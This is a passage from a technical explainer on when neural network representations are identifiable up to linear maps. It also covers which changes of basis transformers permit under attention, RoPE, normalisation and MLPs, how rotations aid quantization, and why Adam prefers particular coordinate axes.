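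There must also be at least K + 1 answers, and K of their difference vectors must be independent. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. Without "coffee", the predictions in the example would determine only the first entry of the first network's representation, and the second entry could be any function of the text. In general, C answers determine at most C − 1 dimensions. If an image classifier has ten classes and a 512-dimensional representation, its predictions leave at least 503 dimensions undetermined. Language models usually have plenty of answers. GPT-2, for instance, has about 50,000 tokens and a representation with roughly a thousand entries.

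The two networks must have representations of the same size and make exactly the same predictions. Their predictions would agree exactly if both networks could represent the true probabilities and were trained on unlimited data to the best possible solution, but real training runs only approach exact agreement.

Roeder and colleagues tested how close two learned representations come to being linear transformations of each other. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds linear combinations of the entries of one representation that correlate as strongly as possible with linear combinations of the other's. The mean correlation is 1 if the two representations are linear transformations of each other.

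The first experiment was designed to meet all the conditions. The inputs were points in a plane, divided into 18 classes by angle, and the representation had two entries. A network of the same architecture supplied the labels, so a perfect fit was possible. The similarity between two training runs rose to its maximum after about 4,000 steps. The second experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and trained networks to identify which lower patch belonged with a given upper patch. Similarity increased with training time, with the amount of data and with the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192.

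The largest experiment compared the four released sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The models' last layers were more similar to each other than three of their earlier layers were, as the theorem suggests. But this was not a strict test, because the models differ in width and make different predictions.

### Linear properties that equivalent models share

Marconato, Weichwald and colleagues (2024) extended the theorem in *All or None* to models of different widths and removed the diversity condition. The inner product does not depend on any part of f(x) that is perpendicular to all the unembedding differences, or on any part of those differences that is perpendicular to all the representations. If the representations use only the first two of three axes and the unembedding differences use only the first and third, just the first axis affects the predictions. Marconato and colleagues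 call the number of dimensions that affect the predictions the model's effective complexity. Two models make the same predictions exactly when they have the same effective complexity and suitable invertible linear maps relate the parts of their representations and unembeddings that affect the predictions.

This helps to explain some regularities in language models. For example, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is roughly parallel to the one from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, if one model has a property like this, every model with the same predictions has it too. This is because an invertible linear map keeps parallel lines parallel and flat boundaries flat.

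The result also covers a type of probe. Suppose we add the question "Is the text written in English?" to many texts and sort them by whether the model then favours "yes" or "no". Equivalent models sort the texts identically because the sorting uses only their predictions. Under the result's conditions, if a flat boundary separates the representations of the two groups in one model, a flat boundary also separates them in the others.

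The conditions are necessary because predictions determine only part of the representation. *All or None* illustrates this with two equivalent models. Parallelograms in the first model's representation are distorted in the second's. So a researcher who finds a linear pattern still has to check whether it lies in the part of the representation that the unembeddings use.

### Agreement between runs and recovery of the true variables

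Two networks can learn the same representation without recovering the variables that generated the data. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines two kinds of identifiability. A representation is statistically identifiable if all training runs that reach the minimum loss produce the same representation, up to a stated group of transformations. It is structurally identifiable if those runs all recover a particular hidden variable of the process behind the data, again up to a group. Both definitions can allow for a small error. In the earlier patient example, the eigenvector method leads researchers to agree on their variables without recovering inflammation.

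Roeder and colleagues' theorem is about statistical identifiability. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves a structural result with a similar argument. It assumes that n hidden variables z generate the input through a fixed, invertible, possibly nonlinear process. The true label probabilities are the softmax of W\*z, where the matrix W\* has one row per label. The network receives only the input, computes a representation h(z) with m entries, and applies a linear readout U to get the label scores.

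What training determines depends on how m compares with the effective dimension, the number of independent directions in z that affect the label probabilities. This number is the rank of W\* after subtracting the average row from every row. If labels depend only on the sum of a student's verbal and mathematical ability, the effective dimension is one.

Zhou and Klindt's first theorem applies when m is at least the effective dimension. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p for the correct label. Every representation that reaches the minimum then has the form

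h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W\* and Uν(z) = 0.

The part of the representation that affects the predictions, Az, is linear in the true variables z. The rest, ν(z), can be any function of z because the readout does not depend on it.

Because m dimensions are enough to reproduce the true probabilities exactly, every optimal network does so. The proof then applies the log-ratio argument with the true process in place of the second network. The rank of A equals the effective dimension, so the representation loses directions in z that never affect the labels. In the student example, the network would recover total ability but not the two separate abilities.

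Which variables the network recovers depends on the assumption that the log-ratios of the label probabilities are linear in z. If they were linear in the squares of the hidden variables instead, the network would recover the squares. "True variables" here therefore means only the variables in which the log-ratios are linear.

In simulations with exactly as many dimensions as needed, Zhou and Klindt recovered the hidden variables almost perfectly with a linear map. This held for two distributions of the variables, whether or not activations had to be non-negative. They also proved that stronger assumptions, such as sparse variables, make it possible to recover individual variables and not just mixtures of them.

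*I Predict Therefore I Am* treats text as generated by hidden discrete concepts. It concludes that next-token training gives a language model representations that approximate the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the context, up to an invertible linear map. Like Zhou and Klindt's theorem, this result holds only if the data came from the assumed process.

### When the representation has too few dimensions

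A network with fewer dimensions than the effective dimension cannot reproduce the true probabilities. Zhou and Klindt state in their second theorem that the best representation for such a network is generically nonlinear in z, meaning nonlinear except in coincidental cases such as two labels having identical weights. The theorem also assumes some technical conditions on the distribution of z.

To prove this, they suppose that a linear representation Az is optimal and derive a contradiction. Since A has too few rows, it sends some directions in z to zero. Along these directions the network gives every label the same probability, although the true probabilities vary. If the representation is optimal, no small local change to it can reduce the loss, so at every point along these directions the average of the label vectors in U, weighted by the true probabilities, must equal their plain average.

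But the weights of different labels grow or shrink exponentially at different rates as z changes, so the two averages can agree everywhere only if all labels have the same vector in U. The network would then give all labels equal probability for every input. Even a weak linear dependence on z would do better, so the linear representation was not optimal.

Zhou and Klindt tested this with an effective dimension of 8 and representations of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 dimensions. They compared a linear encoder with an MLP, using three distributions of the hidden variables and ten runs per configuration. With 2, 4 or 6 dimensions, the MLP's predictions were closer to the true probabilities in every case. With 8 or 10, both encoders matched the probabilities almost perfectly. This supports the claim that a nonlinear encoder is better when the representation has fewer dimensions than the effective dimension.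 A linear encoder was good enough with 8 or more dimensions in these tests, but accurate predictions alone do not establish that the MLP learned a linear encoder.

Roeder and colleagues' theorem still applies below the threshold, so two networks with identical predictions have linearly related representations even if both distort the true variables. Agreement between training runs is therefore weak evidence that either network has recovered those variables.

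*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* examines which information a network keeps when it has too few dimensions to represent everything. Its theory predicts that next-token training favours directions that are both common in the data and useful for prediction. These directions were also the easiest to read linearly in trained transformers and pretrained language models. In general, though, the theory identifies a subspace, not individual named features.

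### Nearly identical predictions

Two networks can make almost identical predictions without having almost linearly related representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* for closeness measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given input, the KL divergence is the average of log(p/p′) over the possible answers, weighted by p, where p and p′ are the probabilities that the first and second networks give each answer. It is the standard measure of closeness between predictions because minimising cross-entropy amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the true probabilities.

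The counterexample is easiest to picture in two dimensions. The unembeddings of several labels lie around a circle of radius ρ, and the representation of each image points most nearly towards the correct label. In the first network, "cat" might lie between "dog" and "horse". In the second, the labels are in a different order, so that "cat" lies between "ship" and "truck", and the images have moved with their labels. An invertible linear map can stretch the circle or reverse the order of the labels around it, but it cannot rearrange them in any other way, so with a suitable rearrangement, no linear map turns one representation into the other.

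Both networks choose "cat" for a picture of a cat and disagree only about the less likely labels. Increasing ρ widens the gaps between the scores, which pushes the probabilities of the other labels towards zero. The KL divergence also goes to zero, because it weights each disagreement by its probability, but the representations do not change. In one simulated pair, raising ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

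Two networks can come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have very different representations. As Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't mean that training will produce such networks.

Image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations showed something similar. The cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in another. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Two networks can therefore perform about equally well with differently arranged representations. However, these two did not make nearly identical predictions, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. Using only two dimensions for ten classes may also have made rearrangements more likely.

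### A distance that does control the representation

The proof of linear identifiability uses log-ratios of probabilities, so a suitable distance must be sensitive to differences between small probabilities as well as large ones. Nielsen and colleagues define one based on log-probabilities. For each label, they rescale both networks' log-probabilities by how much the label's log-ratio to a reference label typically varies. They then measure how much the difference between the two networks' rescaled values varies across inputs. They repeat the calculation with the roles of inputs and labels swapped. The distance is the largest of these values, apart from two small terms needed to make it a metric.

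If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Kε, on a scale from 0 to 1. This bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2K), which is about 0.00065 for a representation with 768 dimensions. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart to meet this condition.

Experiments on a synthetic task suggest the relationship extends beyond this range. Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, and kept those with accuracy above 90%. Wider networks had more similar predictions by this measure and more similar representations, and both similarities varied less from pair to pair.

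Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, propose a simpler measure. The logit distance d is the root-mean-square distance between the two networks' vectors of scores, after shifting the scores for each input so that they add up to zero. The mean canonical correlation is then at least

1 − d²/(Kμ),

where μ is the K-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first network's scores. This eigenvalue is small if the scores barely vary along one of the K dimensions, and the guarantee is then weak.

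A small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance d if every answer's probability is always at least some τ (less than 1/3). Then d² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million.

The choice of measure matters for distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate a "teacher". The usual method minimises the KL divergence between their predictions. In the follow-up paper, Nielsen and colleagues compared it with matching the scores directly:

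| Task | What the student minimised | Student's accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, 7 labels | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| Synthetic data, 7 labels | Squared logit distance | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, 100 labels | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, 100 labels | Squared logit distance | 49.3% | 0.76 |

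A third task used generated images of birds. A linear probe could read attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's representation. Students trained with the KL divergence classified the birds better than the teacher, but probes could identify the attributes in their representations only slightly more often than chance, which was about 3%. Students that minimised the absolute differences between scores were somewhat worse at classifying birds, but probe accuracy on their representations was within 17 percentage points of that on the teacher's.

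On the synthetic and bird data, the students trained to match scores also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it. The students trained to minimise KL divergence had evidently not reached the best solution, so part of the difference may be because matching scores makes optimisation easier, rather than because of the KL divergence itself.

### Earlier layers

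Interpretability researchers often study layers before the last one. The log-ratio argument does not apply to these layers because the layers after them are nonlinear. Nelson and colleagues obtain a weaker result here. Suppose that two training runs give identical outputs and the layers after the representation stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. Distances between outputs are the same in both runs, so distances between representations must be nearly the same too. A rotation, possibly with a reflection and a shift, then nearly aligns the two representations. The remaining error is at most proportional to √(2L + L²), which is zero if the later layers preserve distances exactly.

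This doesn't rule out changes of basis that stretch the representation. The later layers have to undo the stretching, which increases L and weakens the guarantee. Nelson and colleagues note that L is hard to measure in practice. In small networks trained to reproduce images of handwritten digits, where the choice of activation function limited L, a smaller L led to closer agreement between runs.

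They also compared pairs of separately trained public models and measured the average mismatch as a fraction of the diameter of the representation space. For two runs of Pythia-160M, a small language model, the mismatch was 0.219 after the best reordering of the coordinates, 0.150 after the best rotation and rescaling, and 0.131 after the best linear map. For two runs of ResNet-18, an image classifier, the figures were 0.382, 0.206 and 0.175. A linear map leaves a noticeable mismatch in both cases. Most of the improvement over reordering comes from rotation and rescaling, which suggests that separate training runs differ by a narrower range of linear maps than the predictions would allow.

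## Which changes of basis a transformer permits

In a linear model, we can insert S⁻¹S between two weight matrices, for any invertible matrix S, and get another model of the same form. A transformer also normalises its vectors and applies nonlinear functions to them, which rules out many changes of basis. If applying S before such an operation gives the same result as applying it afterwards, the next weight matrix can undo the change with S⁻¹. Otherwise the output changes. The group of permitted changes therefore differs between the attention heads, the residual stream and the MLPs.

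### Attention heads

An attention head multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix W_Q to get a query q, and the vector at another position by W_K to get a key k. Both have d_h entries, often 64 or 128. The inner product q·k determines how strongly the first position draws on the second. For any invertible matrix M, we can replace W_K with MW_K and W_Q with (M⁻¹)ᵀW_Q. The score is then

((M⁻¹)ᵀq)·(Mk) = qᵀM⁻¹Mk = q·k.

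For example, let q = (1, 2), k = (2, 1), and let M have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The new key is (3, 1) and the new query is (1, 1). The score is 4 before and after the change.

The head also computes a value v = W_V y from each vector y it attends to. It adds up the values, weighted by attention, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix W_O. Multiplying every value by an invertible matrix N multiplies their weighted sum by N, so replacing W_V with NW_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged. N can be chosen independently of M. With d_h = 128, M and N each have 16,384 free parameters, and every head has its own pair.

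An attention layer adds the outputs of its heads, so the order of the heads is arbitrary too. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier theorem that an attention layer has no other symmetries. If two layers compute the same function, reordering the heads and applying some choice of M and N to each head turns one layer's weights into the other's. The theorem requires that all the weight matrices have rank d_h and that no two heads have the same product W_QᵀW_K. Almost all weight settings meet these conditions.

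Separate training runs end up in different bases. Tran and colleagues took six-layer image and text classifiers with four heads per layer, re-initialised the first attention layer and trained only that layer, repeating this several times. They then mixed the weights of two runs in varying proportions, which raises the loss if the runs use different bases. Matching the order of the heads left 62–91% of this rise. Also rotating the basis within each head left 10–16%, and using the whole symmetry group left 7–12%. When they re-initialised entire models on large datasets, however, the rise persisted. Either the runs differed in ways that these symmetries don't cover, or the alignment method failed to find the right match.

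### Rotary position embeddings

The scores above do not depend on where the tokens are in the text. Early transformers represented position by adding a position-dependent vector to each input. This preserves the symmetry because the cancellation works for any input.

Most current language models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE). RoPE divides the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The attention score between a query q and a key k is then qᵀRk, where R is a rotation that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. A change of basis that maps k to Mk and q to M⁻ᵀq turns this score into qᵀM⁻¹RMk, so it leaves all scores unchanged only if RM = MR for every distance.

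The M in the example fails this test. Suppose the distance corresponds to a quarter turn, which takes (a, b) to (−b, a). The original key (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2), and its inner product with (1, 2) is 3. The transformed key (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), and its inner product with (1, 1) is 2.

Within a plane, the matrices that commute with rotations are those with rows (a, −b) and (b, a), which combine a rotation with a uniform scaling. A matrix that mixes two planes doesn't commute with R because the planes rotate at different speeds. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) describes the remaining freedom in terms of weights. In each plane, we can rotate queries and keys by the same angle, then multiply the keys by a positive number and divide the queries by it. This leaves d_h free parameters per head instead of d_h². Tran and colleagues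 proved that there is no other freedom, again for almost all weights. RoPE does not act on values, so N can still be any invertible matrix.

Many models also use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys. Any change to the keys then has to be offset in all of those query heads. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts the free query-key parameters that remain. A layer with 32 heads of 128 dimensions has 524,288 without RoPE or grouping, and 1,024 with RoPE and eight groups.

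These changes of basis alter every query and key but leave the residual stream unchanged, so they give no reason to distrust angles between residual-stream vectors. The angle between two keys, however, can change while the model computes the same function, even with RoPE, because we can scale each plane by a different factor. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, conclude that the permitted group depends on where in the network we read the activations.

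### The residual stream

Elhage and colleagues' argument that any invertible matrix can be applied to the word embeddings and undone in the following weights ignores normalisation. In most current language models, each attention or MLP block reads a normalised copy of the residual stream. The usual operation, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned number called a gain. (It also adds a tiny constant before dividing, to avoid division by zero.)

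We can multiply a gain by any positive number if we divide the matching column of the next weight matrix by the same number. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (Shirodkar, 2026) lists this as a separate symmetry. We can therefore set every gain to 1 by multiplying its old value into the matching column of the next matrix.

The remaining part of RMSNorm only rescales the vector by a factor that depends on its length. An orthogonal matrix Q preserves length, so normalising Qx gives the same result as normalising x and then multiplying by Q. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this to rotate whole language models. Every matrix that writes to the stream, including the embeddings, changes from W to QW, and every matrix that reads from it changes from W to WQᵀ. A block that reads the rotated stream computes WQᵀQx̂ = Wx̂, where x̂ is the normalised x, so its queries, keys, values and hidden activations are unchanged.

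Stretching one coordinate fails because it changes the vector's length by a factor that depends on the input. Suppose we double the first coordinate before normalisation and halve it afterwards. The vector (3, 4), with length 5, becomes (6, 4), with length 7.21. Dividing by the new length and halving the first coordinate gives (0.42, 0.55), which is 0.69 times the correct result, (0.6, 0.8). For the vector (4, 3), the same procedure gives 0.59 times the correct result. A fixed weight matrix cannot correct both. Multiplying the entire stream by one positive factor does work, because normalisation cancels that factor, apart from the effect of the tiny constant inside RMSNorm.

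The rotation also has to be the same throughout the model, because each block adds its output to the same vector that earlier blocks have added to. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) shows that each layer could have its own rotation if the architecture included a rotation in every skip connection, the path that carries the residual stream past a block. In a standard transformer with 4,096 residual dimensions, the shared rotation has about 8.4 million free parameters.

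Some models use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the vector's entries. A rotation commutes with this step if it leaves the vector (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged. This condition removes only 4,095 of the rotation's 8.4 million free parameters. Tran and colleagues note that other rotations require rewriting the model first.

### Keeping the gains explicit

Absorbing the gains preserves what the model computes but changes how its weights are stored. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, asks which rotations are possible if each RMSNorm must keep a separate gain for each coordinate. The answer matters for anything that refers to coordinates by number, such as a list of important neurons.

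Suppose RMSNorm applies gains of 1 and 2 to a two-dimensional stream. Rotating the stream by 45 degrees turns the gains into a matrix with 1.5 on the diagonal and entries of size 0.5 off it. RMSNorm can't apply this matrix because it scales each coordinate separately. Swapping the coordinates only swaps the gains, and flipping a coordinate's sign leaves its gain unchanged. In general, the gain matrix stays diagonal under any orthogonal map that only permutes coordinates and flips signs. No other orthogonal map keeps it diagonal unless two coordinates have identical gains in every normalisation that reads the stream.

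Sweeney checked the stored gains of five public models. In one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, 345 coordinates had the same gain, but no pair of coordinates in any of the five models had equal gains in every normalisation. The orthogonal maps these models permit are therefore exactly the signed permutations.

For LayerNorm, the group is smaller because LayerNorm subtracts the average, and flipping only some of the signs can change the result. For example, subtracting the average from (3, 1) gives (1, −1). If we flip the second sign first, we get (3, −1), which becomes (2, −2) after subtraction and (2, 2) after flipping the sign back. Flipping all the signs together avoids this problem, so the group consists of permutations, with or without a flip of every sign.

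To test the theory, Sweeney applied random permitted relabellings to seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. No next-token score, or image-class score in a vision model, changed by more than 0.00013, which is rounding error. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed a score by as much as 105.8. Sweeney also tested a version of TinyLlama with added biases that write to the residual stream, and leaving those biases untransformed produced an error of 10.1.

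### Moving adapters and steering vectors

A LoRA adapter is a small trained update to a model's weight matrices. Sweeney trained adapters to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative, relabelled the base model with a random signed permutation, and moved the adapter across in three ways. The accuracies were:

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with adapter | 0.945 | 0.950 |
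| Relabelled model without adapter | 0.525 | 0.740 |
| Adapter copied unchanged | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| Adapter reordered, signs ignored | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Adapter reordered, signs included | 0.944 | 0.950 |

On Qwen, putting the coordinates in the right order without correcting their signs removed all of the adapter's benefit. About half the coordinates have a negative sign, and each entry of the update at those coordinates is off by twice its own size. The expected squared error is therefore twice the squared size of the whole update.

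Steering vectors also keep their effect when a model's coordinates are relabelled. Sweeney transformed vectors for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal along with TinyLlama's coordinates, and their average effect changed by less than 0.00003. But the indices of a vector's ten largest coordinates changed almost completely, with at most 0.05 of the 10 shared on average before and after the relabelling. A claim that "coordinate 17 controls refusal" therefore makes sense only for a particular labelling.

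If nobody has recorded the relabelling, one can try to recover it by running both models on the same text and matching the coordinates whose activations correlate. Standard methods choose the matches with the highest correlations, so they miss coordinates whose sign has flipped, which have a correlation of −1 with their true partners. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, matching by highest correlation got just under 50% of coordinates right, while matching by the absolute value of the correlation got all of them right.

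Signs also matter when merging models by averaging their weights. Sweeney changed the order and signs of Llama-2-7B's coordinates, fine-tuned the resulting copy on code for 50 steps and averaged it with the original in varying proportions. Without alignment, the loss rose by up to 6.14 above the straight line between the two models' losses. Correcting only the order increased the maximum rise to 7.69, because coordinates with opposite signs then cancelled. Correcting the signs as well removed the rise. For two small models that Sweeney trained from different random starts and did not relabel, the maximum rise was 1.68 without alignment, 0.66 with a fitted permutation and 0.42 with a fitted signed permutation.

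### Coordinates in related and unrelated checkpoints

Two trained models rarely compute exactly the same function, so there may be no exact relabelling between them. Sweeney found that models fine-tuned from a common base mostly keep its coordinates. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was compared with its mathematics version, 96.2% of coordinates best matched the same coordinate in the other model. For several other pairs of base and descendant models, the figure was 100%. The activations can still change a good deal. In the Qwen2.5-1.5B comparison, the median correlation between matched coordinates was only 0.30.

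The numbering of coordinates can help identify which model another was derived from. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was derived from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and every coordinate matched the one with the same number in that model. The match rate was 91.5% for Qwen2.5-Coder, a sibling of the mathematics model, and 0.2% for Qwen2-1.5B, which comes from a separate pretraining run.

Sweeney compared models from separate pretraining runs, looking for coordinates that kept the same partner and sign across several kinds of text, such as encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and code. Only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates did. To test whether the negative signs were real, Sweeney took ten negative pairs, raised one coordinate in Qwen2-0.5B by eight standard deviations and lowered its partner in Qwen2.5-0.5B by the same amount. The resulting changes in the two models' output scores had an average correlation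 of 0.185, compared with −0.010 when the partner was raised instead. The signs therefore carry information, although 0.185 is much lower than the correlation a shared neuron would produce.

For the rest of the coordinates, Sweeney tried to predict the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B from those of Qwen2-1.5B on new text. The best signed permutation did worse than always predicting the average, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of −0.72. A rotation reached 0.15, and a general linear map reached 0.47. Much of the information the two models share is therefore spread over different mixtures of coordinates. The two generations also had different training data, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the random starting point.

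To test whether coordinates can be followed through fine-tuning, Sweeney also relabelled copies of two models, fine-tuned them for 1,500 steps and tried to recover the known correspondence between pairs of runs. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, comparing the final checkpoints recovered 60.3% of coordinates on average, and chaining together matches between checkpoints two steps apart recovered 91.1%. For Llama-3.2-1B, chaining did slightly worse than direct comparison (66.9% against 70.3%). In one Llama run, two very bad matches among 750 reduced recovery to 0.3%. Assuming that fine-tuning had not moved any coordinates gave the right answer every time, so the errors came from the matching.

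Sweeney also proves that no method can recover such a correspondence from outputs alone, because all relabelled versions of a model have the same outputs.

### MLP hidden layers

As Elhage and colleagues pointed out, the nonlinear function in an MLP's hidden layer rules out most changes of basis. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), whose entries add up to 1. If we add the entries before applying ReLU, the result is 0. In general, no later weight matrix can correct this difference, because the sum doesn't determine the separate entries.

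Reordering the hidden neurons is always possible, as long as we reorder the rows of the first weight matrix and the columns of the second in the same way. What else is possible depends on the activation function:

- **ReLU:** We can multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and divide its output weights by it, because ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x) for positive c.
- **GELU and SiLU:** These smooth alternatives to ReLU generally permit neither rescaling nor sign flips.
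- **Tanh:** Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), we can flip the sign of a neuron's input and output weights together. Sweeney cites a 1992 proof by Héctor Sussmann that networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons and no redundant neurons have no symmetries beyond permutations and these flips.

Most recent language models use a gated MLP, which computes two vectors from its input. It applies SiLU to one, the gate, and multiplies the result entry by entry with the other, which goes through no nonlinearity. Sweeney points out that we can multiply any entry of this second vector by any positive or negative number and divide the corresponding output weights by the same number without changing the MLP's output. Gated neurons therefore have an arbitrary sign and scale, but each still has its own axis.

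*Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) gives two reasons why a gated MLP does not permit a rotation of its hidden layer. Neither SiLU nor entry-by-entry multiplication commutes with the rotation. In the case of multiplication, rotating two vectors and then multiplying them gives a different result from multiplying them and then rotating the product.

### Rotating models to compress them

Engineers use these symmetries when they quantize a model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and the largest entry of a vector determines how far apart those values must be. Trained transformers often have a few unusually large coordinates, which make the rounding coarser for all the others. A suitable rotation spreads the large values across more coordinates. For example, it can turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which has the same length but half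 the maximum.

QuaRot does this with randomised Hadamard matrices, which are orthogonal matrices whose entries all have the same absolute value. A later method, SpinQuant, learns the rotations instead. According to *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025), QuaRot can run Llama-2 and OPT models with 4-bit weights, activations and stored keys and values with almost no loss of accuracy.

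A rotation adds no computation at run time exactly where the transformer has the symmetry, because the weights can absorb the rotation there. *ConQuR* (2026) uses one rotation for the residual stream, shared across all layers, and another inside each attention block, and merges both into the weights. It can also rotate the queries and keys after RoPE and the hidden activations of the MLP, but the weights cannot completely absorb these two rotations, so the model has to apply them each time it runs.

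Bento and Seabra learn their rotations through brief additional training. They do not rotate queries and keys, because RoPE permits too few rotations to be useful, and they rotate the MLP's hidden activations at run time, which makes the MLP 3–5% slower. At full precision, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B had a perplexity of 9.56 with or without the rotations, as the symmetry implies (lower perplexity means better text prediction). With 4-bit weights, perplexity was 27.69 without the rotations and 16.76 with them. Rounding acts on each coordinate separately, so two models that were equivalent before quantization are no longer equivalent afterward.

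The gains in perplexity did not always carry over to other tasks. With 4-bit weights and activations, the rotations raised the smaller model's average accuracy on five reasoning tests from 40.0% to 42.3% but lowered Llama-2 7B's from 60.9% to 59.4%. The perplexity figures also come from a single passage of 2,048 tokens. Still, the equal scores at full precision are direct evidence that these models can run in a different basis.

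| Component | Permitted changes of basis | What rules out a larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys without RoPE | Any invertible matrix for each head | Nothing |
| Queries and keys with RoPE | A rotation and a scaling in each plane | Rotations that depend on the distance between tokens |
| Values and outputs | Any invertible matrix for each head | Nothing |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains absorbed | Orthogonal maps and one overall scale | Division by the vector's length |
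| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains explicit | Signed permutations | A separate gain for each coordinate |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm, gains explicit | Permutations with one global sign | Separate gains and subtraction of the average |
| Hidden layer of an ordinary MLP | Permutations, plus positive rescaling for ReLU or sign flips for tanh | A nonlinear function of each entry |
| Hidden layer of a gated MLP | Permutations, rescaling and sign flips | The nonlinear function and entry-by-entry multiplication |

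## Whether training prefers particular axes

We can rotate a transformer's residual stream and adjust the weights to compensate without changing the model's function, but training may be more likely to produce some rotated versions than others. The version it produces depends on the starting weights and on the optimiser, the rule that converts gradients into weight updates. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

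### Gradient descent and Adam

The gradient g lists how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent changes the weights by −ηg, where η is the learning rate. If an orthogonal matrix Q rotates the weights without changing the loss, the gradient at the new weights is Qg, so the next step is −ηQg, the original step rotated. Two runs that start from rotated copies of the same weights and process the same data therefore remain rotated copies of each other.

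Starting weights usually come from a Gaussian distribution that makes all rotations of a given start equally likely. All rotations of the final model are then equally likely too, so chance determines which basis each run ends up in.

This argument works only for orthogonal maps. If an invertible matrix S stretches the weights, the gradient is multiplied by (S⁻¹)ᵀ, as readouts are, so the new step is not S times the old one. Gradient descent therefore behaves the same way under every rotation, but not under every map in GL_K(R).

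Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square. It changes the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where ε is a tiny constant. On the first step, every weight moves by about the same amount, in a direction that depends only on the sign of its gradient. If the gradient is (3, 1), Adam moves along (1, 1), ignoring the minus sign. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83) and Adam again moves along (1, 1), but this step is (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. Gradient descent moves along (3, 1) in the original coordinates in both cases.

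Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces Adam's dependence on the axes to its squaring of each gradient entry, which does not commute with rotation. Squaring does commute with reordering the coordinates and removes their signs, so Adam behaves the same only under signed permutations, which reorder coordinates and flip their signs. RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor also depend on the axes, while momentum, Shampoo, Muon and a version of Adam that divides all entries by one shared number do not.

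To test this, Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. Both models in a pair initially computed the same function, but one had randomly rotated queries and keys. After one Adam step, their outputs differed by four orders of magnitude more than those of models that differed only by a tiny perturbation. By the end of training, the product W_QᵀW_K, which does not depend on the basis, differed by 56%. With stochastic gradient descent, rotated pairs stayed as close as perturbed ones.

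So Adam's solution depends on the coordinates in which the computer stores the weights, but it does not follow that anything in the trained model lines up with them.

### Outlier coordinates in the residual stream

The first sign of such alignment was the few unusually large coordinates that make quantization difficult. Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers these coordinates have values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. If the basis were random, a large feature would spread across all d coordinates, contributing roughly 1/√d of its size to each.

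Elhage and colleagues reproduced the outliers in a model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional residual stream. They counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates had at least one outlier over a test set of about 131,000 tokens.

They also wanted a measure without a threshold, so they chose kurtosis. The kurtosis of an activation vector is the average fourth power of its entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. The entries of a random direction in many dimensions look like draws from a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector with 1,280 entries, all zero except one, has a kurtosis of about 1,280.

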